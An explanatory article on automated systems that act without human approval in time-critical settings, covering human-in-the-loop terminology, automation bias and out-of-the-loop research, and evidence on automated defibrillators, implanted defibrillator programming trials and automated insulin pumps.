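# AI and automated systems that act without a human in time-critical settings: failure risks and when the practice can be justified

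## What it means for a human to be out of the loop

Some machines act before any person could approve or stop what they do. An airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash. An implanted defibrillator shocks a heart in a deadly rhythm while the patient is losing consciousness. Hospitals, airlines, armed forces and stock exchanges rely on systems that act alone. Many of these systems are conventional automation, which follows fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance. Others use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from large numbers of examples. This is what people now usually mean by artificial intelligence (AI).

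In either case, the worry is that nobody can correct the system in time when it is wrong. How much that matters depends on how well a person would have done in its place, and a person at the controls often does worse than expected.

### In, on and out of the loop

The word "loop" probably comes from control theory, the study of machines that correct themselves. A thermostat measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. A person can have different roles in such a cycle, or none.

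With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. For example, a banking app may fill in a payment but send nothing until the customer presses "confirm". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a driver uses cruise control. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene before the action takes effect. A household circuit breaker, for example, cuts the current before anyone knows there is a fault.

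You can tell whether a person is in the loop or on the loop by asking what happens if they do nothing. A payment that needs their approval stays unsent, while a car that they only supervise keeps going. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure, treats this as the crucial distinction because approval is part of the decision and an override is not.

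The labels describe individual actions, so different labels can apply to the same machine, such as a car with cruise control and an airbag. Even when humans are out of the loop, their earlier decisions affect what happens. For example, someone chose the current at which a circuit breaker trips.

A human may be left out of the loop because people cannot react in time, or because they lack the expertise or local knowledge to react well. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) mentions both reasons. Balancing the load on an electricity grid within milliseconds is purely a problem of time. When skilled people are scarce, the event may unfold over hours or weeks, slowly enough for a competent specialist to deal with it, but no specialist is available. Hiring and training can fix that shortage, but they cannot make anyone react in a millisecond.

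### The time budget

An effective human response means that a person notices a problem, understands it, decides what to do and acts before the harm occurs. The steps resemble the military cycle of "observe, orient, decide, act". Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, model a person and a machine as two such cycles, linked to each other and possibly running at very different speeds. As a budget, the condition is:

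time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

The time until harm and the time a person needs to respond are both counted from when the fault begins, which may be well before an alarm sounds. The following two examples and their figures are invented. In the first, a valve sticks open in a paint factory and a tank will burst in six seconds. In the second, a blood test at a rural clinic shows a salt imbalance that will become dangerous in four hours, and the only doctor covers several clinics.

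| Step | Paint factory (invented) | Rural clinic (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 second | 30 minutes |
| Understand | 8 seconds | 5 hours 10 minutes, of which 5 hours is waiting for the doctor |
| Decide | 2 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Act | 2 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Total | 13 seconds | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| Time until harm | 6 seconds | 4 hours |

The factory operator is seven seconds late. Skipping the decision would save only two of those seconds, and a second operator would save none, so the tank needs a relief valve that opens by itself. The clinic patient's illness progresses more slowly, and having a doctor in the building would cut the total time to 1 hour 20 minutes. A shortage of skilled people therefore adds to the response time like any other delay, but a second doctor could remove this one. Response times also vary, and a response that is fast enough on an average night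 can be too slow on a busy one.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) sorted industrial failures by speed. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand. With somewhat faster failures, drilled responses can give the operator more time, provided the operator practises them often on a realistic simulator. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Where engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process.

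Automation can itself use up the time an operator has to respond. An automatic controller compensates for a growing fault, which keeps the readings normal until it can no longer do so. By the time the operator notices a problem, most of the available time has gone. A machine can also give advice that takes too long to understand. Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical air traffic control assistant that proposes a new landing order the human controller cannot understand in time. They took the idea from a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency.

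### Why a person who is present may still fail

Bainbridge's paper explains why the obvious remedy of seating someone next to the machine helps less than it should. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with what they could not work out how to automate, which is watching the system and taking over when it fails. The paper is an argument based on earlier studies and experience in process plants, not an experiment, but later research has supported much of it.

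Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators' minds also wander, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research on this and its connection with automated work. If a computer processes more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

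Taking over is even harder. Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this. The handover, when a system passes control back to a person, tends to come when something has already gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have neither. Physical skills fade without use, and an operator who is out of practice makes the process swing around its target, then struggles to tell whether the fault or the correction is causing the swings.

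Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied the handicap that operators of automated systems suffer when the automation fails and they have to take over. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then let it fail. Low situation awareness (a poor grasp of what was going on) was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept during the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. The delay came after people already knew that something had failed, so it used up part of the time they had to respond. We cannot infer from a single laboratory task how many seconds a pilot or a nurse would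 lose.

*From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a later review by Endsley, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less likely to be able to take over when they must as a system becomes more reliable. The more reliable system can still do less harm overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system fails 100 times a year and its operators miss 20% of the failures, which leads to 20 accidents. An improved version fails only 10 times, but its operators are so out of practice that they miss 80% of the failures. Accidents fall to 8, but anyone who assumed the operators would still miss only 20% would have predicted 2.

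People also tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, even when it is plainly wrong. This tendency is called automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports an experiment on a computer aid for cockpit tasks. Participants followed deliberately false prompts from the aid 65% of the time, although the flight instruments contradicted them. They also missed about 41% of events that the gauges clearly showed but the aid did not flag. Participants without the aid missed 3% of the same events.

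Such an aid can still reduce missed events. Ignoring false prompts, and making the generous assumption that people never miss an event the aid announces, it does so as long as it announces more than about 93 of every 100 events. At that point people miss 41% of the other 7, or roughly 3, which is about as many as they miss with the gauges alone. If the aid announces fewer events than that, people do better without it.

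Requiring a human to approve every action does not remove the difficulty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects recent evidence on AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own and occasionally ask the user's permission. Users who face a long series of these requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its stated plan says. The paper makes the case that current agents wear down the abilities that supervision requires, and some of its evidence consists of users' own accounts. Still, the pattern is close to what Bainbridge described in control rooms.

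A person assigned to check a system provides only nominal oversight if they lack the time, information or skill to change the result. The system is in practice acting alone, even though the person is formally in or on the loop and the arrangement may appear to meet a legal oversight duty such as the one in the European Union's AI Act. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a review of meaningful human control, makes time part of the definition, requiring that people be able to make informed choices soon enough to influence the system.

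### Terms for comparing systems

When nobody can step in, safety depends heavily on whether the system has a safe state, a condition it can enter by itself to limit harm until a person arrives. A driverless car, for instance, may pull over and wait for a remote helper. Some systems have no easy safe state. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in flight, which somebody or something must stabilise because it cannot simply shut down.

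Operating limits, which engineers often call the operational design domain, are the stated conditions, patients or tasks for which a system may act alone. These limits are harder to enforce than to state because, as Larwood and colleagues note, a system may have difficulty detecting that it has reached them.

A common-cause failure is one fault or event that affects many units at the same time. For example, a faulty software update might cause ten thousand pumps to make the same error on the same morning, whereas ten thousand nurses will not all make the same slip at once.

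A detection system's sensitivity is the share of true cases it finds, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears. The share of its alerts that are correct depends on both, and on how common the condition is. If a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is given to 1,000 people, 20 of whom are ill, it finds 18 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 healthy people, so most of the people it flags are healthy.

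The comparison is with what would happen without the system, which could be expert care, ordinary care, delayed care or none. In the invented clinic above, software that treated the patient at once might do worse than a doctor at the bedside but much better than a doctor who rings back after five hours.

### Where case-by-case approval ends

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides clinical software into five levels of autonomy and marks the point at which a clinician stops approving each action. The third column of the table applies these levels to the clinic patient as an illustration.

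| Level | Name | What the software might do for the clinic patient | Who releases the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Display the test result and the relevant guideline | The clinician |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend a treatment and dose | The clinician |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order and hold it for approval | The clinician, by approving this order |
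| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Issue the order itself, within a fixed range of doses | The software |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the treatment over several days and adjust its approach | The software |

Humans stop approving each case between levels A2 and A3, at what Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary. A level applies to one action in one workflow, so the same program can be at A1 for one drug and at A3 for another.

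The scale does not match the three loops exactly. A2 puts a human in the loop, but A3 can leave a human either on the loop or out of it. The human is on the loop if the clinic holds each automatic order for an hour so that a pharmacist can cancel it, and out of the loop if treatment starts at once. A2 also requires approval that is explicit, informed and specific to the case, so a doctor who clears forty prepared orders without reading them does not meet the requirement.

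Other work places the transfer of authority at nearly the same point. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, also from 2026, identifies the step from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition. Physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* made an unprompted distinction between tools they consult and systems that start and coordinate work, and they expected such systems to bring new monitoring duties. Liu and Liu offer their scale as a proposal and say that independent studies must still test whether different assessors would place the same system at the same level.

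## Defibrillators that shock without a clinician

A defibrillator passes an electric current through the heart to stop a chaotic rhythm so that a regular one can return. Two types use conventional automation to work without a clinician. An automated external defibrillator (AED) hangs on the wall of an airport or school for any passer-by to use. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is placed inside a patient at risk and acts without anyone's help.

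### The minutes before a shock

In ventricular fibrillation (VF), the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping, and the patient collapses within seconds. Without chest compressions, irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes, according to *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 review. Compressions can delay this injury, but they do not end VF. Only a shock does that, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018), which explains its approval of the Powerheart family of automated external defibrillators (AEDs). The agency estimates that survival falls by 7% to 10% with every minute between collapse and shock.

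Estimates of how quickly the chance of survival falls vary, partly because chest compressions slow the decline. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (2026) cites a loss of 10% to 12% per minute without compressions and 3% to 4% with them. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 Dutch patients who collapsed in front of a witness, most of whom received compressions before the ambulance came. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% lower relative chance of leaving hospital alive, which compounds to about 54% of the original chance after ten minutes. The first shock also ended the fibrillation less often after a delay, in 93% of patients who received it within six minutes but 75% of those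 who waited more than sixteen.

Stieglis and colleagues suggest that emergency services aim for six minutes from call to shock. Advanced medical teams often cannot arrive that quickly. In greater Paris, they usually reach the patient more than ten minutes after the first responders, who also need time to travel, as Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024) note in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*. A clinician already beside the patient could easily meet the target, but one is almost never there, and this absence is a bigger problem than slow human reactions.

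### How an AED analyses the rhythm

1. The bystander sticks two pads to the patient's bare chest. The pads pick up the heart's electrical signal and later carry the shock.
2. A recorded voice tells everyone to stop compressions, because these distort the signal. The pause usually lasts 8 to 20 seconds, though the Paris device needs only 5 for its standard analysis.
3. The software measures features of the signal, such as its rate and height, and sorts the rhythm into "shockable" or "non-shockable". Clear VF is shockable, and so is a very fast rhythm from the lower chambers, known as rapid ventricular tachycardia (VT). A normal rhythm is not. Nor is a flat line, because a shock cannot restart a heart that has no electrical activity.
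4. If the rhythm is shockable, the device charges and then either gives the shock or asks for permission to give it. Otherwise it tells the bystander to resume compressions.
5. The device repeats the analysis after about two minutes.

The FDA distinguishes two types of AED in its guide *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*. A semi-automated model prompts the user to press a button before it gives a shock, while a fully automated one gives the shock by itself.

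The shock button formally puts a human in the loop, but it lets a bystander only withhold a shock, not order one. They can withhold it by leaving the button alone, switching the device off or pulling off the pads, but pressing the button before it flashes does nothing. With a fully automated model, they can prevent the shock only by switching off or disconnecting the device before it fires. Neither type lets an untrained person judge the rhythm, so the button provides only nominal oversight of the diagnosis. The bystander can at least see whether anyone is touching the patient, which matters because the FDA's list of risks includes accidental shocks to rescuers.

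### Missed and wrong shocks

The American Heart Association (AHA) set performance goals for this software in 1997. The table compares those goals with field results from rescues between 1999 and 2016, which the manufacturer of the Powerheart devices gave the FDA. The percentages are sensitivity for shockable rhythms and specificity for the others.

| Rhythm | Correct advice | AHA goal | Powerheart in the field (analyses) |
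|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ("coarse") VF | Shock | Over 90% | Over 93% (1,035) |
| Rapid VT | Shock | Over 75% | Over 97% (58) |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100% (428) |
| Other organised rhythms | No shock | Over 95% | Over 96% (965) |
| Flat line | No shock | Over 95% | Over 99% (1,969) |

The American Heart Association set no performance goal for "fine" ventricular fibrillation, a weak form in which the benefit of a shock is uncertain. The Powerheart software advised a shock in 56% of those cases.

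The goals allow more missed shocks than wrong ones. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* defends this priority on the ground that a wrong shock can itself cause a cardiac arrest. Even a low error rate on non-shockable rhythms can also produce many wrong shocks when those rhythms are common. Gao, Liu and colleagues, in *Evaluation Of A Shock Advisory Algorithm In An Automated External Defibrillator*, checked a Philips model against the judgement of three clinical experts. Only about one analysis in eight involved a shockable rhythm. The device detected 312 of 324 shockable rhythms and wrongly advised a shock in 3 of 2,205 non-shockable ones. With a specificity of 95%, it would have wrongly advised about 110 shocks.

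Children's heart rhythms are harder for defibrillators to classify. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a 2025 study of children's cardiac arrests in Paris, the software missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms and wrongly advised a shock for 3 of 1,515 non-shockable ones. Seven of the nine misses were fine ventricular fibrillation or rapid ventricular tachycardia, and the study included only a dozen examples of these two rhythms combined.

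These figures cover only the software. In *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017) also looked at what people did with the device. They examined 3,310 analyses from 1,114 recordings.

| Error | Number | Device | Operator or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device wrongly advised a shock | 44 of 1,091 shock advisories | 15 | 28 (1 unknown) |
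| Device wrongly advised no shock | 26 of 2,219 no-shock advisories | 20 | 6 |
| Nobody delivered the advised shock | 59 of 1,091 shock advisories | 0 | 59 |

People or circumstances accounted for 72% of the errors. Only two of the 44 wrong advisories led to a shock that changed the patient's rhythm, but 67 of the 1,073 analyses with a shockable rhythm ended without an AED shock.

Zijlstra and colleagues suggest that fully automatic AEDs might prevent most of the errors, which seems optimistic. In 33 of the 59 undelivered shocks, the operator failed to give the shock, and an automatic model would probably have given it. Those 33 cases are only a quarter of all 129 errors. Most of the others involved someone removing the device, switching it off or disturbing the analysis, which automation does not prevent.

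Between January 2014 and August 2016, Powerheart devices were involved in 19 reported deaths. The manufacturer traced 11 to pads that users had not properly peeled from their liner and 5 to users who pressed the shock button too early. The other three devices had damaged speakers, so users heard no instructions. The manufacturer has an interest in blaming users, and a button that people press too early is arguably a design fault. A fully automated model would not have needed a button press in the five cases where users pressed too early.

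AEDs sometimes shock patients when they shouldn't. Calle, De Leeuw and colleagues (2016), in *A fatal combination of situs inversus, pregnancy and cardiac arrest*, describe an AED that shocked a patient several times, probably because the software mistook a fast rhythm with unusually small heartbeats for VF. But most errors are failures to shock, which leave the patient roughly where they would have been without a device.

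A much more common problem is that nobody fetches an AED. CARES (2026), a US registry, recorded 140,144 cardiac arrests outside hospital in 2025, and only 10.5% of the patients survived. Bystanders used an AED in 2.5% of cases, excluding arrests that emergency crews witnessed and those in nursing homes or healthcare facilities. Of the patients on whom bystanders used an AED, 32.9% survived. This figure overstates the AED's effect, because someone who collapses near an AED is probably also near people who can help.

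### The implanted defibrillator

An ICD monitors the heart through a wire and can deliver a shock with no human involved. Its basic rule requires the heart rate to stay above a programmed limit for a programmed time.

Some devices use heartbeats to measure how long a fast rhythm must last before they treat it. A setting of "18/24" means that 18 of the last 24 intervals between beats must be short enough, while "30/40" requires 30 of the last 40. At 200 beats a minute each interval lasts 0.3 seconds, so the first setting takes at least 5.4 seconds and the second at least 9. Many devices then try anti-tachycardia pacing, a painless burst of rapid pacing, before they give a shock. Doctors can also switch on tests that compare the pattern of the beats with the patient's normal rhythm.

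Heart rate is a crude guide to danger because the upper chambers can also race and drive the lower ones past the device's limit without putting the patient in immediate danger. In an analysis of an earlier trial, MADIT II, such rhythms caused more than 80% of inappropriate shocks, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. A device may also count one heartbeat twice by mistaking the T wave, the electrical trace of the heart resetting itself, for another beat. A damaged wire can produce electrical noise that looks like a fast rhythm.

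Unlike most people attached to an AED, a patient shocked by an implanted defibrillator may be fully awake. The shock is painful and often frightening, and MADIT II patients who had received an inappropriate shock were about twice as likely to die. It is unclear whether the shocks caused the deaths. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*, a 2025 overview, cites evidence that repeated shocks set off by atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the heart's upper chambers, are associated with a worse outlook, while shocks from a faulty wire are not. If the shocks themselves did all the damage, those from a faulty wire should be just as dangerous, so some of the extra deaths probably reflect sicker hearts.

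The Jewel, a defibrillator worn on the body, gives a conscious wearer time to postpone a shock. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the device, it sounds an alarm and later waits a further eight seconds before it fires. The wearer is on the loop, because the device delivers the shock unless they intervene. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes something similar for implants, using a phone app. The idea is attractive because a patient who can respond is in less immediate danger, but an unconscious patient cannot respond, so the device would have to treat the lack of a response as consent.

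### The MADIT-RIT trial

Doctors originally programmed ICDs to act fast. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they believed that a short detection time and a low rate limit were necessary to prevent sudden death, and they accepted extra shocks as a consequence. In the Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy (MADIT-RIT), published in 2012, the cardiologist Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients who had an ICD as a precaution to one of three programs. The table shows how long each program waited before starting treatment.

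| Program | 170–199 beats per minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Moss and colleagues followed the patients for an average of 1.4 years and counted both pacing and shocks as therapy. They compared the programs by hazard ratio, which is roughly the risk at any given moment relative to the conventional program. The ratio for a first inappropriate therapy was 0.21 with the high-rate program and 0.24 with the delayed one, so both reduced the risk by more than three-quarters. The ratio for death from any cause was 0.45 with the high-rate program and 0.56 with the delayed one, but the result for the delayed program narrowly missed statistical significance.

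So the devices that waited longer before treating, or treated only at a faster heart rate, did less harm. They also gave less *appropriate* therapy, without any increase in bad outcomes. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the trial, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), infers that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop by themselves. This undermines the common practice of counting an ICD's successes by the rhythms it ends. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a 2026 review, notes that when a device ends a fast rhythm, doctors learn that the treatment worked, but not that the patient would otherwise have died.

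The fall in deaths is less certain than the fall in unnecessary treatment. The American College of Cardiology called the mortality result hypothesis-generating and said the pacing bursts, not just the shocks, may have done harm. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues re-examined the data in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* because the cause of the fall in deaths remained unclear. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, funded the trial, although a finding that devices should act less often does not obviously serve its interests.

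Other studies support the finding on unnecessary treatment. In PREPARE, an earlier study of 700 patients, 9% of those with devices set to wait longer before treating received a shock in the first year, against 17% of comparable patients from previous trials. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that in ADVANCE III, a randomised trial, the 30/40 setting led to fewer inappropriate shocks than 18/24 without increasing fainting. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices did not respond to heart rates below 220 beats a minute. Doctors attributed no deaths to that setting.

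In an editorial on the MADIT-RIT trial, which Stuart reported in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", and accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias. The trial shows that designers had handled a large group of doubtful cases as if they were ventricular fibrillation (VF). It does not show that treatment for VF can be delayed, because all three programs in the trial began treating the very fastest rhythms within 2.5 seconds. Similarly, some aircraft systems wait until the last moment before they take control.

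### Settings and shock rates since the trial

*Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, a Japanese registry study, describes how programming changed after 2012. Before then, the study's doctors generally set devices to treat rhythms above 150–170 beats a minute, with a more urgent response above 185–200. The later recommendation was to reserve the urgent response for rates above a limit of 200–250. For rates from 170 up to that limit, it called for the device either to wait 60 seconds before treating the rhythm or only to record it.

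With modern programming, about 7% of patients receive an inappropriate shock within four years, according to the paper that proposes the phone app. The rate varies by device. Some newer ICDs keep the wire under the skin instead of threading it through a vein into the heart, which makes them more prone to misreading the T wave. McIntyre (2025) pooled results from two randomised trials of these devices. Of the 57 patients with a subcutaneous device who had an inappropriate shock, 30 had no filter to weaken the T wave in the signal when the first shock occurred.

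Many patients do not yet benefit from improvements like these because doctors programmed their devices before the trials, and someone has to call them in to change the settings. People control an ICD through those settings. A doctor cannot undo a wrong shock, but can review the device's recordings afterward and change the rule for the next time.

### Machine learning

Machine learning might remove one of the AED's weaknesses, the pause in compressions while the software analyses the rhythm. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* describes a neural network that removes the disturbance compressions cause in the signal before the usual shock software analyses it. *Comparison of Neural Network Structures for Identifying Shockable Rhythm During Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025) tests networks that classify the rhythm during compressions. Most of this work uses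 recordings, and in 2024 Didon and colleagues found no evidence that any AED on the market used such methods. *Rethinking the 2-minute rule in adult basic life support cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2025 review, notes that the international resuscitation committee makes only a weak recommendation, to study analysis during compressions in trials or other research.

Conventional software can already do part of the job. Didon and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, tested an AED on 285 patients in Paris. The device analyses the rhythm during compressions and prompts for a pause only if it detects a shockable rhythm. It then checks again on a clean signal before advising a shock. The first analysis detected 92.9% of VF but correctly classified only 86.5% of flat lines as non-shockable. After the second check, the device did not advise a shock for any of the 535 flat lines.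 However, 28% of patients had at least one needless pause in compressions, typically of ten seconds. A neural network could be used in the same way, so that its mistakes would interrupt compressions for a few seconds instead of causing a wrong shock.

### Why people accept these devices

An AED makes one narrow decision, whether a heart rhythm is shockable, and experts can check that decision afterwards against the recording. Untreated VF is almost always fatal, so for a patient who has already collapsed, even a device that missed one shockable rhythm in ten would be far better than waiting. The FDA similarly concludes that patients would accept the risks of an AED because the alternative is death.

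Regulators also have error rates to examine. A hospital study done before the Powerheart software went on sale found that it detected all 92 shockable episodes, but in the field its sensitivity for clear VF was nearer 93%. US regulators, however, originally let manufacturers sell many AEDs through a lighter procedure that relies on similarity to existing devices. They tightened the rules in 2015, after the FDA had received about 72,000 reports involving AED failures in under ten years, according to Safety+Health. Manufacturers must now show evidence of safety and effectiveness before approval and report problems afterwards.

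The argument that the patient would almost certainly die without a shock is weaker for an ICD. Its patient is usually awake and well and may go years without needing a shock, so each false detection harms someone who was in no immediate danger. The argument is similarly weak for an insulin pump that sets its own doses, since it acts all day on people who are mostly fine. The case for letting an ICD act alone depends heavily on its settings, and for years doctors chose settings that gave many patients unnecessary treatment.

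## Insulin pumps that set their own doses

Insulin is the hormone that lets the body's cells take in glucose, the sugar in the blood. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas makes almost none, so people with the condition must take insulin for life. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and coma. If they take too little, their glucose rises, and after some hours the body burns fat instead of glucose and acids called ketones build up in the blood. This emergency, diabetic ketoacidosis, can be fatal.

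An insulin dose that worked yesterday may be wrong today because of a meal, a run or a cold. A specialist would usually have time to work out a better dose, but no clinician can watch one patient round the clock. Patients and parents therefore make the decisions themselves, and the patient is asleep for about a third of the time. Automated pumps take over many of these decisions.

The pumps are conventional automation and adjust insulin doses by formula. *Diabetes and technology*, a guide for general physicians, explains that in the usual "hybrid" system the wearer must still request a dose for each meal. The wearer is on the loop while awake and can pause the insulin, but is in practice out of the loop while asleep unless an alarm wakes them.

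### One control cycle

1. A sensor under the skin estimates blood glucose and sends the reading to the pump, in many systems every five minutes.
2. The software forecasts where glucose is heading, often about half an hour ahead, from the recent trend and the insulin still at work in the body.
3. The pump changes its background flow of insulin, the basal rate. Control-IQ+, the software in pumps made by Tandem Diabetes Care, can raise, lower or suspend this flow, according to Innolitics' *K243823* (2025), a copy of its US clearance record.
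4. If the forecast is above a set threshold, the software can also give a single extra dose, a correction bolus.
5. Built-in limits cap what the software can deliver. For the twiist pump, for example, the user sets a maximum basal rate, and ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators, gives a recommended setting of five times the highest normal rate.

A five-minute cycle means 288 decisions a day, about 96 of them during eight hours of sleep.

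In a hypothetical example, a sleeping woman normally receives 0.8 units of insulin an hour, and one unit lowers her glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Her pump delivers this normal rate if her forecast glucose is above 110 mg/dL, half of it between 71 and 110, and none at 70 or below.

| Time | Reading (mg/dL) | Trend per minute | Forecast for 30 minutes later | Insulin flow (units per hour) |
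|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 150 | Falling by 1 | 120 | 0.8 |
| 2:20 | 130 | Falling by 1 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 2:50 | 100 | Falling by 1 | 70 | 0 |
| 3:20 | 80 | Falling by 0.5 | 65 | 0 |
| 3:50 | 75 | Steady | 75 | 0.4 |

By 3:50 the pump has withheld 1 unit of insulin, 0.2 in the half-hour at reduced flow and 0.8 in the hour with no flow. Once it had taken full effect, that unit would have lowered her glucose by about 40 mg/dL, from 75 to a dangerous 35. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered or give her sugar, so it has to cut the flow well before her glucose is low.

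### Trials and everyday use

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019), the trial that established these pumps, randomly assigned 112 people to an automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor without the automation. According to the review *New closed-loop insulin systems*, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, known as time in range, rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% in the control group. The increase equals about 2.4 hours a day. Time spent with low glucose also fell. The control group was a demanding comparison because its members also had a glucose sensor and attended university centres.

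Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, pooled 11 randomised trials with 901 participants. Automated pumps increased time in range by 11.5 percentage points overall, 19.7 points at night and 8.5 points by day. The night-time increase is about an hour and a half over an eight-hour night. We would expect a larger benefit at night if the pump mainly replaces a person who is asleep.

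The gains may also be large for people who switch from injections. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a trial of older pump models at 32 centres. The trial measured HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over roughly three months. Among participants who started above 8%, HbA1c fell by 0.7 percentage points more with the pump than with injections. Those who started at 8% or below spent 4.8 percentage points less of their time with low blood glucose, or about 69 fewer minutes a day.

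Emergencies are rarer, so studying them requires many more participants. In *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (2025), Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues followed 13,922 people aged 2 to 20 at 250 diabetes centres, mostly in German-speaking countries. Everyone had a pump and a glucose sensor, and about half also had automated dosing.

| Outcome | Automated | Not automated |
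|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 64% | 52% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, per 100 patient-years | 5.59 | 6.63 |
| Coma from low glucose, per 100 patient-years | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ketoacidosis, per 100 patient-years | 1.74 | 0.96 |

The difference in severe hypoglycaemia was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. For every 1,000 patients, there were about 3 fewer comas and 8 more cases of ketoacidosis a year. Karges and colleagues adjusted for known differences between the groups, but the patients were not randomly assigned, so other differences may remain.

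The randomised trials also found more ketoacidosis with automated pumps, with seven cases against one in the control groups. Steiman de Visser and colleagues conclude that the pumps do not increase adverse events, which is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that ketoacidosis was 2.24 times as frequent (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42). Eight cases are very few, but the larger German-led study makes the difference harder to dismiss. Brown's trial was too small to be likely to detect the problem. Its automated group contributed 56 patient-years, and the rate found by Karges and colleagues would predict about one case in that time.

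Rare failures therefore tend to show up in complaints, so how a company handles complaints affects safety. MedTech Dive reported that in January 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Beta Bionics, which makes the iLet pump, partly about how it handled complaints of severe high and low glucose.

### False sensor readings

Abbott (2025) announced on 24 November 2025 that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave readings lower than the true level. The fault came from one production line, which had supplied about 3 million sensors in the United States alone. Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, none in the US. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. These reports describe harm potentially linked to the sensors and do not prove that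 the sensors caused each case.

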